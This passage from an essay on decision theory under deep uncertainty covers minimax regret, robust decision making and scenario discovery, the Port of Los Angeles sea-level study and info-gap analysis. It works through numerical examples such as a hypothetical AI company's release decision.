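|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 12 | above 6/11 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 7 | never |
| C | 0 | 12 | 10 | below 6/11 |

The rule selects B. B is at least as good as A only if *p* is 5/11 or less, and at least as good as C only if *p* is 7/11 or more, so no probability makes it at least as good as both. A coin toss between A and C would be worth 5 if damage is mild and 6 if it is severe, which is better than B in either case. The complete class theorem therefore does not apply to B once the government can randomise.

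Rennels and colleagues could not have chosen a policy like B, because every policy on their list is best for some model. But their list also leaves out policies that are best only for a planner who is unsure which model is right, such as the equal-weight policy, and so it excludes many of the compromises an uncertain government would most want to consider.

### Beliefs chosen by minimax regret

A person can also use minimax regret to decide what to believe. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) considers someone who wants to know which of two equally likely states is true. She receives reports that are all equally accurate, but she doesn't know how accurate. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, which would make them useless, to 100%. Her regret depends on how far her belief is from what she would believe if she knew the reports' accuracy.

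Che and his co-authors chose minimax regret because a maximin version would be trivial. The decision maker would plan for the worst case, in which the reports are useless, so she would ignore them all.

Suppose she gets one report and has to state a probability *a* that it is right. If the penalty is the square of the gap, her regret is (*a* − 1/2)² if the reports are useless and (1 − *a*)² if they are perfect. If their reliability is somewhere in between, her regret is less than the larger of these two. That larger regret is smallest when *a* is 3/4, so she states 75%.

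The least favourable prior gives a 50% chance that reports are useless and a 50% chance that they are perfect. Someone who held this prior would also state 75%, as would someone certain that reports are right exactly three times in four.

As in Wald's seed problem, the least favourable prior changes with the amount of data, so it cannot be a belief about the source. With many reports, it gives about a 52% chance that they are useless and a 48% chance that they are slightly informative. In the second case, it puts their accuracy at about 58% when there are 100 reports, but only 50.8% when there are 10,000.

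The drawback is that she learns slowly. Suppose 60 of 100 reports favour one state. She would give that state a probability of about 88%, by Che and colleagues' formula for large samples. Someone who knew that each report was 60% accurate would give it more than 99.9%. If the reports are informative, she will eventually become almost certain, but with large samples she always draws weaker conclusions than the evidence justifies.

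## Carbon taxes and technology subsidies: counting the futures in which a policy works

Under minimax regret, one or two extreme models can determine the choice of a climate policy. Analysts using robust decision making, the RAND method, instead look for a policy with what the method's developers call "small regret over a wide range of plausible futures". Mogensen and Thorstad, who quote this definition, found no guidance on how small the regret has to be, so decision-makers presumably set their own limit. What makes a range wide is also unclear, since someone has to decide how much weight to give one group of futures relative to another.

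In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, an early application of the method, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should subsidise clean energy as well as tax carbon. They compared a tax, a subsidy, and both together. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but fell back to $100 if the world economy shrank. The subsidy covered 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended when that technology had half the market, or after 15 years if its share was still less than a fifth.

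According to standard economics, a carbon tax alone is the most efficient policy unless early buyers of a new technology benefit everyone else, for example by making it cheaper to produce or by showing how well it works. Robalino and Lempert therefore simulated an economy of businesses that learn from each other, want different things from a technology, and may see its price fall as more of them adopt it. They compared the policies in four steps.

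1. They set plausible ranges for the uncertain parameters in a model with more than 40. They also required the model to reproduce the energy markets and emissions of 1995, and ruled out any technology that went from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years.
2. A search algorithm found 1,611 combinations of parameter values that met these requirements. Projected emissions over the following century ranged from about 1 billion to over 30 billion tonnes of carbon a year.
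3. They used these combinations to find the parameters that mattered most for the spread of clean technology. They kept four of them and added a fifth, for the damage from climate change.
4. They varied these five parameters over a grid and held the others at their average values. At each point, they calculated each policy's regret in world output from 1995 to 2045, compared with the best of the three policies.

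The subsidy alone was never a viable response to climate change. The tax alone did best when early buyers brought little benefit to others, and using both did best in most other cases. Robalino and Lempert then searched about 5,000 more combinations of assumptions for exceptions. Apart from some cases where the results varied too much to identify a best policy, they found that the tax alone did best only when businesses learned nothing from each other, when they learned little and all wanted the same things, or when energy costs had no effect on economic growth.

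Searching for exceptions doesn't require probabilities, because one clear exception disproves a general claim. But the search can't show how much weight a government should give the exceptions.

### Which probabilities favour the subsidy

Robalino and Lempert dealt with this by asking which probabilities would lead a decision-maker to prefer each policy, and they mapped the answers. The regions of the map are implied intervals for two probabilities at once: that early adoption has large social benefits, and that climate damage is serious. The tax alone has the higher expected value only when both probabilities are fairly low. They conclude that policymakers should prefer the combination if they see only about a one-in-three chance (odds of 1 to 2) that the social benefits are important.

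To draw the map, they had to decide how to spread probability within each group of cases. Social benefit had six levels, from negligible to large. They gave one probability to the lowest and divided the rest equally among the other five. They treated the three levels of climate damage in the same way.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that adding the subsidy changes output by the following amounts.

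| Level of social benefit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from adding the subsidy | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

If levels 1 to 5 are equally likely, the average gain across them is 4. The subsidy is then worth adding if their combined probability is above one third, because a one-third chance of gaining 4 balances a two-thirds chance of losing 2. But a government might expect any benefits to be modest and divide the probability between levels 1 and 2 only. The average gain would then be 1, and the threshold would rise to two thirds. Two governments could therefore both put the chance of social benefits at 50% and still disagree about the subsidy.

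The published map is still a good way to present the choice, because readers can see which opinions support which policy and compare them with their own. But analysts often then summarise their results as the share of futures in which a policy succeeds, and that share depends on a probability distribution that is much harder to see.

### Scenario discovery

Later users of the method usually look for a policy's weak points with a technique called *scenario discovery*. The most common version works like this:

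1. Run the policy in thousands of sampled futures and mark each one as a success or a failure, depending on whether the result meets a chosen standard.
2. Start with a "box" that contains the full range of every parameter, and therefore every sampled future.
3. Cut a thin slice off one end of one parameter's range. The algorithm tries every possible slice and removes the one that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
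4. Repeat until the box contains only a few futures. This gives a series of smaller and smaller boxes.
5. Choose a box that is easy to describe, such as "high climate damage and slow learning", and that captures the failures well.

Analysts use two measures to judge how well a box captures the failures. *Coverage* is the share of all failures inside the box, and *density* is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Suppose a policy fails in 300 of 1,000 futures, and a box contains 250 futures, of which 200 are failures. Its coverage is 200/300, or 67%, and its density is 200/250, or 80%.

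Both are shares of a sample, so a density of 80% means that the policy has an 80% chance of failing under the conditions in the box only if the analyst sampled futures in proportion to their real probabilities. Analysts usually sample evenly across each parameter's range instead, because nobody knows those probabilities.

### Wind speed or wind pressure

The result of even sampling depends on which quantity the analyst samples, so the method isn't neutral. Let *x* be the peak wind speed a town will face, as a fraction of the highest plausible speed. Suppose a cheap building standard succeeds if *x* is at most 0.7. If the analyst samples *x* evenly from 0 to 1, the standard succeeds in 70% of futures.

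The pressure of wind on a wall is proportional to the square of its speed, so an engineer might sample *x*² evenly instead. The standard succeeds if *x*² is at most 0.49, so it succeeds in only 49% of the engineer's futures. The second policy in the table is an expensive programme to strengthen buildings, worth its cost only if *x* is at least 0.4.

| | Speed sampled evenly | Pressure sampled evenly |
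|---|---|---|
| Futures in which the cheap standard succeeds | 70% | 49% |
| Futures in which the strengthening programme succeeds | 60% | 84% |
| Density of the box "*x* above 0.6" for failures of the cheap standard | 75% | 80% |
| Coverage of the box "*x* above 0.8" for the same failures | 67% | 71% |

The analyst would recommend the cheap standard and the engineer would recommend the strengthening programme, although they agree about the physics, the buildings and the range of possible winds. They differ only in the weight they give to strong winds. The top tenth of wind speeds makes up 10% of the analyst's futures and 19% of the engineer's.

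If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, a policy's expected utility is its probability of success. So someone who picks the policy with the most successes makes the same choice as an expected-utility maximiser whose prior is the sampling distribution. The match is closer than in Wald's seed problem, where the statistician had to derive the prior, because here the analyst enters it before the first run.

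Some results don't depend on the sampling. Both researchers would find that the cheap standard fails above 0.7 if they ran enough cases near that speed. They would also agree that a standard that works up to 0.8 is at least as good as one that costs the same and works up to 0.7, because it succeeds in every future where the other does. Weights matter when each policy succeeds in some futures where the other fails, as with most disputed policies.

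Counting successes also leaves out how bad the failures are. Suppose that 5% of the AI company's sampled futures contain a dangerous model. If the company calls any result of at least 0 satisfactory, holding succeeds in every future and releasing succeeds in 95% of them, so the company holds. If it requires at least +5, holding never succeeds and releasing succeeds in 95% of futures, so the company releases. It does so even though releasing has an expected utility of −40. In both cases, the company would make the same choice if a catastrophe had a utility of −10 billion instead of −990.

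### Studies that changed the sampling

In *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022) tested how much the sampling matters for flood protection along the Po River in Italy. They simulated 4,500 floods of a size that has a 0.2% chance of occurring in any year. The main unknown was how high the water would have to rise to break each of 52 stretches of levee. They first followed the usual practice and sampled these levels evenly over the top 2 metres of each levee. They compared raising some levees, strengthening them and doing nothing, and counted a result as satisfactory if damage stayed below a threshold that it exceeds in about a quarter of the simulations with the existing levees.

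They then replaced the even distribution with 15 bell curves, which ranged from a belief that the levees were weak to a belief that they were strong. They could reweight the existing results instead of running the model again. Each run's weight is its probability density under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. In the wind example, giving each evenly sampled speed a weight of 2*x* changes the analyst's 70% to the engineer's 49%. The original count is the case in which every run has a weight of 1.

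| Flooded area | Best measure under even sampling | Best measure under the 15 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strengthen (100% satisfactory) | Always strengthen |
| 2 | Strengthen (81%) | Always raise |
| 3 | Raise (79%) | Always raise |
| 4 | Raise (76%) | Raise if levees are weak, do nothing if strong |
| 5 | Do nothing (74%) | Raise if levees are weak, do nothing if strong |

In the second area, the measure that ranked first under even sampling did not rank first under any of the alternatives. In the fourth and fifth, the best measure depended on beliefs about the strength of the levees, which even sampling was supposed to make unnecessary. The results for the first and third areas were much more secure.

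Small differences in the table may be noise, because reweighting many inputs at once can leave a few runs with most of the weight. This study had 52 uncertain breach levels and only 4,500 runs. The 15 curves are also illustrative, and Ciullo and colleagues recommend asking experts for realistic ones.

*Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* compares four sets of futures for the Colorado River basin, where hundreds of rights-holders compete for water. The first set is centred on recent history, the second comes from climate projections, the third comes from reconstructions of the distant past, and the fourth is an even sample wide enough to cover the other three. The ranking of users by how well they could withstand a change in water supply depended on which set was used. The study also questions the usual practice of sampling each factor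 independently, which can make extremes that occur together look too rare.

Ciullo and colleagues also describe a study by McPhail and colleagues of an imaginary lake, in which different ways of generating futures changed the policies' robustness scores but not their ranking. They also cite Reis and Shortridge, who repeated an analysis with four distributions and found that scenario discovery identified different conditions as dangerous depending on the distribution. So a change in sampling doesn't always change the decision, but an analyst can only find out by trying other distributions, which takes little computation with reweighting.

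### Counting futures and counting priors

Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the appeal of robustness may depend on a hidden probability measure. They start from a complaint about the rules for sets of priors. Under maxmin expected utility, the AI company considers only the expert who says 5%, and under E-admissibility it may follow any one expert. It seems unwise to base a decision on one or two priors when many more support a different choice. But the range from 0.1% to 5% contains infinitely many priors, so "many more" has no meaning until someone chooses a way to measure parts of the range.

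Two precursors of robust decision making used equal weights openly. One is the *domain criterion*, which Martin Starr set out in 1966 for people who have no idea which state is likely. They consider every possible prior, weight all the priors equally, and choose the option that is best under the largest share of them. In the original release example, holding is best under 99% of priors, so a company that followed Starr would hold. Starr preferred this to giving the states equal probabilities, which he thought made the choice too sensitive to one particular prior.

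In 1972, Rosenhead and two colleagues measured the robustness of a first step by the share of acceptable long-term plans it leaves open. If a city has ten acceptable transport plans and could still carry out seven of them after building a tram line, the tram line scores 70%. The three noted that their criterion is equivalent to treating all possible plans as equally probable, with a utility of 1 for each acceptable plan and 0 for the others.

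Giving priors equal weights can lead back to a single prior, by an argument of Savage's. If the AI company thought every value from 0.1% to 5% was equally likely to be the correct probability of catastrophe, its own probability would have to be the average, 2.55%. Mogensen and Thorstad add that it would be strange to have too little evidence for a precise probability of catastrophe but enough to assign precise probabilities to its possible values.

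Supporters can reply that a measure is a probability only if it is spread over a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and a set of priors need not be such a list. Many philosophers who favour sets of priors think that vague evidence calls for an equally vague opinion, which the whole set represents, so no single prior in it is the correct one. On this view, the size of one part of the set isn't the chance that the truth lies there, and there is no reason to average the priors.

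Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this is. People may find the measure attractive only because they are treating it as a probability. Users of robust decision making also often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests there is a correct value to know. The reply also doesn't help the AI company decide which measure to use. Holding had more support when the company measured its range in percentage points, but releasing had more when it used ratios.

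The reply fails when analysts count futures instead of priors, as they usually do in robust decision making. Exactly one future will happen, so weights over the futures behave like a prior. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that it is harder here to answer the objection that the method implicitly uses probabilities.

An analyst can still sample evenly without believing that all futures are equally likely, because even sampling is a sensible way to cover the whole range. The sample acts as a prior once someone counts the successes and uses the total to choose a policy.

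### Good enough or best

Starr's criterion counts the priors under which an option is best, whereas robust decision making usually counts the cases in which it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad show why this matters by treating each prior as a voter. Suppose that 60% of priors favour a tax with a subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone, so the combination wins under Starr's criterion. If the government instead considers a generous and a modest version of the subsidy, and each is best under 30% of priors, the tax alone wins with 40%. Since any policy can come in many versions, the result may depend on how many versions of each the government considers.

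Counting every option that is good enough avoids this, because both versions of the subsidy can count as good enough under the same prior. This works only if the standard is fixed, such as a certain level of income per person. If the standard is low regret, as is common in robust decision making, adding an option can mean that an old one is no longer good enough, and the choice can change as it did under minimax regret. Lempert and colleagues favour regret partly because decision-makers don't want to look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard is better, especially for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

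### Framing a decision without ranking the options

Lempert defends robust decision making as a method for framing problems rather than for choosing a policy. Its users, he argues, can apply whatever decision rule they like once they understand the choice.

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, gives the best case for this view. He points out that decision theorists usually start from a finished table of options and states, and say little about how to draw it up. His example is a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The study started with the standard that demand should be met in full with a probability of at least 95% in any year. It then identified the combinations of temperature and rainfall under which the existing reservoirs would fall short of that standard. This divided all possible climates into two states, "too dry" and "wet enough".

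Climate scientists then only have to judge how likely the climate is to be "too dry", which is much easier to do credibly than forecasting the region's whole climate. But a slight shortfall and a severe one both count as too dry, so the division doesn't show how bad a shortage would be. It also applies only to the policy it was based on, so larger reservoirs would need a different dividing line.

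Used like this, the method leaves the probability judgment to a later stage, where people can see and debate it. Robalino and Lempert's map does the same, as does the Port of Los Angeles study, which compares an explicit probability threshold with scientific estimates. The objection about hidden priors has little force against these uses. It applies when an analyst reports that a policy "succeeds in 70% of futures" and leaves readers to treat this as a reason to adopt it.

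Lempert can't avoid the objection entirely in this way, because he also recommends robustness as a standard for choosing, and Mogensen and Thorstad assess it as one. They also consider whether the method could instead be justified as a practical aid that tends to produce good decisions. Lempert and colleagues agree that this needs testing, but the method is only a few decades old, and many of the policies it informs will take longer than that to show results.

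### Use for AI

Lempert continues to argue for wider use of robust decision methods. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) writes that some transformation of society is inevitable, and that experts who rely on predictions in such a period can lose the public's trust. He wants them to use several models and work out robust policies with the people affected.

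In 2026, supporters of these methods proposed applying them to AI governance. Software would generate tens of thousands of futures, and policy organisations would use them to identify events that would ruin their plans, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced AI chips are made.

Any count of these futures would depend on how the analyst chose the categories. Suppose an analyst lists four possibilities: a blockade of chip exports, a blockade of the materials needed to make chips, an invasion, and no crisis. If the software combines each possibility equally often with everything else, 75% of the futures contain a crisis over Taiwan. Merging the two blockades reduces this to 67%. A plan that works only in a crisis would look robust in both cases, although the analyst never judged a crisis to be likely.

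Robalino and Lempert could discard parameter values that contradicted the history of energy markets. People modeling how governments would respond to very capable AI would have much less history to test their model against, so they would have to rely more on their own sense of what is plausible. Without counting futures, they could still learn when a plan fails. If it fails whenever a blockade begins before other countries can make their own chips, for example, a government can try to increase chip production elsewhere and watch for signs of a blockade, and it can judge separately how much to spend on these measures.

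## The Port of Los Angeles: a probability threshold from robust decision making

A government that knows which conditions would make its plan fail still has to judge how likely those conditions are. In their study of the Port of Los Angeles, Sriver and colleagues first worked out how high that probability would have to be to change the port's decision, and left judging the probability itself until last. The study, which Lempert co-authored, appeared as a white paper in 2012 and in a journal in 2018.

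The port has twenty container terminals. Their edges are about 3.7 metres above mean sea level, and high-voltage cables run beneath them at 2.8 metres. The highest water on record there in the past century was about 1.5 metres above normal, so only an extreme rise in sea level would threaten the cables. But the port upgrades a terminal only once every few decades, and protecting it then costs much less than at any other time. The port had to decide whether to "harden" a terminal at its next upgrade, assumed to be in 2020, or risk a much more expensive rebuild later.

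### The cost of waiting

If the port doesn't harden the terminal and floods stay rare, it pays nothing. If floods become too frequent, Sriver and colleagues assume that it will rebuild the terminal early and lose the remaining years of its life. The cost is

upgrade cost × (*L* − τ)/*L* × e^(−0.05τ)

where *L* is the terminal's planned lifetime in years and τ is the number of years until the port has to rebuild. The last factor discounts future costs at 5% a year.

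Suppose hardening costs 1% as much as the upgrade and the terminal should last 100 years. If floods force the port to rebuild after 40 years, it loses about 8% of the cost of an upgrade, so hardening would have been a bargain. If the port doesn't have to rebuild until year 75, it loses only 0.6%, which is less than hardening would have cost.

The answer depends on several uncertain inputs, which Sriver and colleagues treated differently according to how much they trusted the evidence.

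| Input | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Year of the decision, height of the cables, cost of hardening, discount rate | Known values |
| Ordinary sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warmer water | A probability distribution fitted to about two centuries of measurements |
| Speed of any abrupt extra rise from melting ice | Range: 0 to 30 mm a year |
| Year in which the abrupt rise begins | Range: 2010 to 2100 |
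| Increase in storminess (how widely hourly water levels vary around the yearly average) | Range: 0 to 10% |
| Lifetime of the terminal | Range: 30 to 100 years |
| Yearly chance of flooding at which the port would rebuild | Range: 5% to 50% |

The last two inputs depend partly on future managers' decisions, so climate scientists can't supply probabilities for them. When in doubt, Sriver and colleagues prefer a range to a probability distribution. An unnecessary range only adds computing time, but a distribution that nobody should trust can lead to a policy that fails when the future turns out differently.

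### Where the 7% comes from

They ran the calculation for 500 combinations of the five inputs that had only ranges, averaging each result over 700 equally likely versions of ordinary sea-level rise. Hardening lost money in 327 of the combinations and saved money in the other 173. In a few, it saved up to 20 times what it cost.

Scenario discovery then picked out three conditions that together describe most of the futures in which hardening pays:

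- an abrupt rise of at least 14 mm a year if it begins in 2010, or 0.3 mm a year more for each year it begins later;
- a terminal that lasts more than 50 years;
- an increase in storminess of more than about 3%.

For example, an abrupt rise beginning in 2050 would have to be at least 26 mm a year. With ordinary sea-level rise added, the first condition implies a total rise of about 2 metres by 2100. The amount of flooding the port would tolerate made little difference.

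All three conditions held in 113 futures, and hardening paid in 109 of them. The port should therefore harden if it thinks this combination is likely enough. If *P* is its probability, the break-even point is where

*P* × average saving when the conditions hold = (1 − *P*) × average loss when they do not

This gives a threshold of about 7%, so the average saving was about 13 times the average loss. As defined for the AI company, the implied interval is 7% to 100% for hardening and 0% to 7% for not hardening.

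The threshold still depends on implicit weights. Sriver and colleagues calculated the two averages by weighting all futures with the three conditions equally, and did the same for the other futures. They describe 7% as a lower bound, because the futures with the largest savings may be less likely than the rest. If the average saving were half as large, the threshold would be about 13%. But hardening also saved money in 64 of the 387 futures outside the scenario, and giving these more weight would lower the threshold. So 7% is a lower bound only if the weights outside the scenario are about right.

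Counting futures would be a poor guide here too. Hardening failed in about two thirds of them, but it saved money on average over the whole sample because the three conditions held in 23% of futures, well above the 7% threshold. Sriver and colleagues do not base a recommendation on either figure, because they used the sample only to explore what could happen.

### Comparing the threshold with the evidence

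Sriver and colleagues used two published assessments to estimate the chance of meeting the sea-level condition. A 2008 assessment of how fast ice could physically flow into the sea gave a range of about 0.3 to 2.5 metres by 2100, with 0.95 metres most plausible, after adjustments for local conditions and for uncertainty about how much warmer water expands. California's official 2010 guidance gave a range of about 0 to 2.1 metres after a similar local adjustment. They fitted a humped probability curve to the first range and a flat one to the second, because the state had not named a most plausible value. The chance of meeting the condition was 14% under the first curve and 16% under the second.

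These figures are close because two differences between the assessments nearly cancel out, so their agreement doesn't make them precise. The first assessment allows a higher maximum, while the second gives more weight to values near its own maximum. The flat curve also relies on the principle of indifference. Sriver and colleagues say that such estimates are imprecise but can still inform the port's judgment.

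Both figures are about twice the 7% threshold, so the decision depends on the other two conditions. For the whole scenario to reach 7%, the chance that both the terminal lasts more than 50 years and storminess rises by more than 3% must be at least 44% or 50%, depending on which figure is used. If the two conditions are equally likely and independent, each must have a probability of at least about 66% or 71%.

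Sriver and colleagues thought this was too much to expect. The port had built its first container terminals in the 1960s and overhauled them in the 1980s, so it had no experience of one lasting 50 years. Some studies found no sign that storms would get worse, others found that they were already getting worse in some places, and projections for the coast near San Francisco reached 3% only at the top of their range. Sriver and colleagues concluded that the port might reasonably choose not to harden, even if hardening cost only 1% as much as the upgrade.

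The conclusion is sensible, but it depends on how much weight the port gives to large increases in storminess. If the port spread its probability evenly over the ranges in the table, it would give the storminess and lifetime conditions a chance of about 70% each, or 49% for both, which is right at the threshold. If it considered increases of only up to 5%, the chance of both would fall to about 27%, which is clearly too low. The calculation also multiplies the three probabilities as if the conditions were independent. If the warming that melts the ice also makes storms worse, the combination is more likely than calculated.

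### Four facilities and the port's own prices

In the 2012 version, Sriver and colleagues repeated the analysis for three other parts of the port. The conditions differ between facilities because lower facilities flood sooner.

| Facility | Height above mean sea level | Assumed cost of hardening (share of upgrade) | Lifetime condition | Threshold for the scenario | Estimated chance of the sea-level condition | Chance needed for the other two together |
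|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminals, top | 3.70 m | 0.1% | over 75 years | 11% | 14–16% | 69–79% |
| Terminals, underside | 2.80 m | 1% | over 50 years | 7% | 14–16% | 44–50% |
| Berths 206–209 | 2.32 m | 5% | over 50 years | 10% | 13–16% | 63–77% |
| Alameda and Harry Bridges Crossing | 1.87 m | 25% | over 30 years | 14% | 34–35% | 40–41% |

The thresholds are not directly comparable, because Sriver and colleagues assumed a different hardening cost for each facility, chosen to be low enough for the port to consider hardening. The port estimated that hardening would cost about 25% as much as the upgrade at every facility. That cost would have to fall by a factor of 5 for the berths, 25 for the underside of the terminals and 250 for the top to reach the assumed levels.

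At the port's own price, the decision whether to harden the underside needs no judgment of likelihood. Hardening was assumed to cost 1% as much as an upgrade, and the largest saving in any of the 500 futures was about 20 times that, so hardening never prevented a loss of more than about 21% of the cost of an upgrade. If hardening cost 25% as much as an upgrade, it would lose money in every future, so no probability of the scenario could justify it.

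Only the crossing was worth serious consideration. Its lifetime condition is met across the whole range that Sriver and colleagues considered, so the decision depends on whether the port thinks there is at least a 40% chance that storminess will rise by more than about 2%. The evidence on storms doesn't settle this, and the port has to judge the probability itself.

### The same decision with probabilities throughout

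Sriver and colleagues also analysed the underside of the terminals in the more usual way, starting with probabilities. They gave the two sea-level assessments equal weight. They treated all increases in storminess from zero to 5% as equally likely, and all values of the port's tolerance of flooding from 5% to 50% as equally likely. They had no basis for a distribution over the terminal's lifetime, so they showed the results for each lifetime separately.

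The chance that hardening would pay was below 1% for terminals lasting up to about 50 years, and at most 16% for one lasting 100 years. This analysis also favoured not hardening when hardening cost 1% as much as the upgrade.

The agreement is reassuring but unsurprising, since both analyses use the same cost model, sea-level assessments and decision rule. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, describes the port's criterion as least expected cost and says that the 7% threshold applies to a risk-neutral decision-maker. The port study is therefore an expected-utility calculation that leaves one important probability for the decision-maker to supply.

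The port does not need an exact probability. If every probability it takes seriously is below 7%, it can decide not to harden without choosing between them. If some are above 7% and others below, it needs another rule, such as maxmin expected utility, or a better reason to trust one estimate. The method can therefore reduce the judgment to whether the probability is above or below 7%, but the port still has to make that judgment.

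Sriver and colleagues argue that this order shows more clearly how much a recommendation depends on weak evidence. The standard analysis combines a well-supported distribution for ordinary sea-level rise with a guess about storms, and the result does not distinguish between them. An analyst could vary the inputs afterwards to see how much each one matters, but the port study makes this the main part of the work. Sriver and colleagues accept that starting with probabilities is simpler when decision-makers trust the estimates.

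### When people disagree

*Protecting Critical Infrastructure When the Costs and Benefits are Uncertain* (Lempert 2013) presents the port's decision as an argument between two people. One wants to wait, because only extreme sea-level rise and storm surge could flood the terminals. The other wants to harden now, because it would cost much more to discover later that the port was unprepared. An analyst who starts with a forecast must first persuade both of them to accept it. Lempert would instead include both people's expectations among the 500 futures.

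Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, call this approach "agree-on-decisions", as opposed to "agree-on-assumptions". Two people can reach the same decision for different reasons. Suppose they give the three conditions these probabilities:

| | Abrupt sea-level rise | Higher storminess | Long lifetime | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 16% | 90% | 30% | 4.3% |
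| Second person | 5% | 60% | 90% | 2.7% |

The first thinks the port will replace the terminal before it floods, and the second doubts that the ice will melt so fast. Both of their estimates are below 7%, so they can agree not to harden without settling their argument about the ice. A third person who gave the conditions 30%, 70% and 70% would get almost 15% and want to harden. The analysis would show all three where they disagree, but it wouldn't establish who is right.

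Kalra and colleagues think that starting with assumptions leads to bias, deadlock and decisions that fail when the forecast is wrong. They point out that American economic growth fell outside professional forecasters' 90% ranges in 6 of 18 years, about three times as often as it should have. They also cite estimates of the benefits of protecting New Orleans from hurricanes, which ranged from $0.6 billion to $140 billion depending on scientific assumptions and on ethical views about risk and inequality. Anyone who dislikes a recommendation based on one such estimate can dispute the estimate.

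Lempert adds that people are more willing to explore an unwelcome possibility if they don't first have to say how likely it is. He thinks this helped engage the port's staff, who could look at how an extreme rise would affect their terminals before deciding whether to take it seriously. The results also show which research would be most useful. A better estimate of future storminess could change the decision about the crossing, while one of the port's tolerance for flooding would hardly affect the decision about the terminals' underside.

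There is less evidence that this order of work leads to better decisions. Lempert describes an experiment in which people preferred seeing each option's expected value across the whole range of probabilities to seeing a ranking based on a best estimate. In another study, most participants understood the results of scenario discovery, though some experts found them harder to follow than ordinary scenarios. Neither result shows that people made better decisions. Lempert also notes that the method may not suit agencies whose rules require a single best estimate and ranking.

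The port later took a more traditional approach to planning for rising seas. Its *Sea Level Rise Adaptation Study* (2018) used the top of each projected range as a worst case, and also a middle value for 2100. It found that container terminals had very low vulnerability, but that storm tides could flood some liquid-cargo terminals by 2030. *Port of Los Angeles’ Resiliency in Capital Improvement Projects* (2022) reports that the port now considers sea-level rise when it invests in new infrastructure, to avoid expensive changes later. The 2018 study's highest figure for 2100 was 66 inches (about 1.7 metres), which is less than the roughly 2 metres in the scenario that would justify hardening the underside of the terminals. Anyone who treated 66 inches as the worst case would therefore have ruled out that scenario without asking whether its probability was above 7%.

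## Emissions policy under info-gap analysis

A planner who takes the top of a range as her worst case needs to know where the range ends. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed *info-gap analysis* for problems where nobody knows this. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim 2012) gives long-range climate models as an example. Scientists disagree so seriously about these models that an analyst may be unable to put an upper limit on their error. But she can still work out how large a model's error would have to be before a policy gave an unacceptable result.

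She does this in five steps.

1. Make a best estimate of whatever is unknown, such as a cost, a probability or a whole curve.
2. Surround the estimate with nested sets. Each set contains every error up to a certain size, called the *horizon of uncertainty*. She doesn't have to say how large the true error could be.
3. Set a requirement, which is the worst result she would accept.
4. For each option, find the largest horizon at which it still meets the requirement everywhere in the set. This is the option's *robustness*.
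5. Choose the option with the greatest robustness.

Ben-Haim (2011) shows in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* that a stricter requirement can never increase an option's robustness. If the analyst requires exactly the result her best estimate predicts, the robustness is usually zero, because any unfavourable error makes the option fall short. He therefore advises aiming for a result that is good enough and using the slack as a margin for error.

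### The requirement decides

Suppose the AI company's best estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 0.2%. The expected utility is then 8 for releasing and 0 for holding.

| Required expected utility | Probabilities at which releasing meets it | Probabilities at which holding meets it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | up to 0.5% | none | Release |
| +1 | up to 0.9% | none | Release |
| 0 | up to 1% | all | Hold |
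| −40 | up to 5% | all | Hold |

Only releasing qualifies if the company requires at least +1, but if it requires only 0, it holds, because holding tolerates any error. The requirement therefore determines whether the choice implies a probability of catastrophe below or above 1%. The company's best estimate is 0.2% in both cases, so when it holds, it acts as if catastrophe were at least five times as likely as it estimates.

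Ben-Haim considers it an advantage that the choice depends on what the chooser needs. She should keep the present situation if it is good enough and its results are well known, and try something new if it is not good enough. This is sensible when the need is real, for example when a regulator sets a maximum failure rate or a firm has to survive a crisis.

The AI company has no such obvious need. Raising its requirement from 0 to 0.01 would switch its choice from holding to releasing, though 0.01 seems too small a difference to matter that much. If the requirement were +1, holding could never meet it, so the company would release even if its best estimate were 0.85%, only 0.05 percentage points below the point of failure.

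### The same emissions problem, analysed twice

Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied info-gap analysis and robust decision making to the same choice between greenhouse gas emissions paths in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012). Jim Hall had already used info-gap analysis for flood management.

The comparison used a version of DICE-07, a model of the world economy and climate. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) describes this version, in which the ocean circulation that carries warm water north through the Atlantic can collapse, at great economic cost, if carbon dioxide passes an unknown level. People in the model may also learn more about this threshold over time. According to Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, a draft of the comparison tested four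 strategies in 2,662 futures, which differed in four uncertain inputs.

The two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". The similarity is only modest evidence that either method is reliable, since both analyses relied on the same climate model. Hall and colleagues identify three differences between the methods:

- **The order of the analysis.** An info-gap analyst starts from a best estimate and works outwards, while robust decision making usually starts with the whole collection of futures.
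- **Losses and gains.** Info-gap has a second measure, *opportuneness*, for how small an error could make a much better result possible. Users of robust decision making often measure regret, which combines losses and missed gains in one number.
- **Imprecise probabilities.** An info-gap analyst can treat a probability as one more uncertain estimate and put nested sets around it. In the port study, the analysts left probabilities until last.

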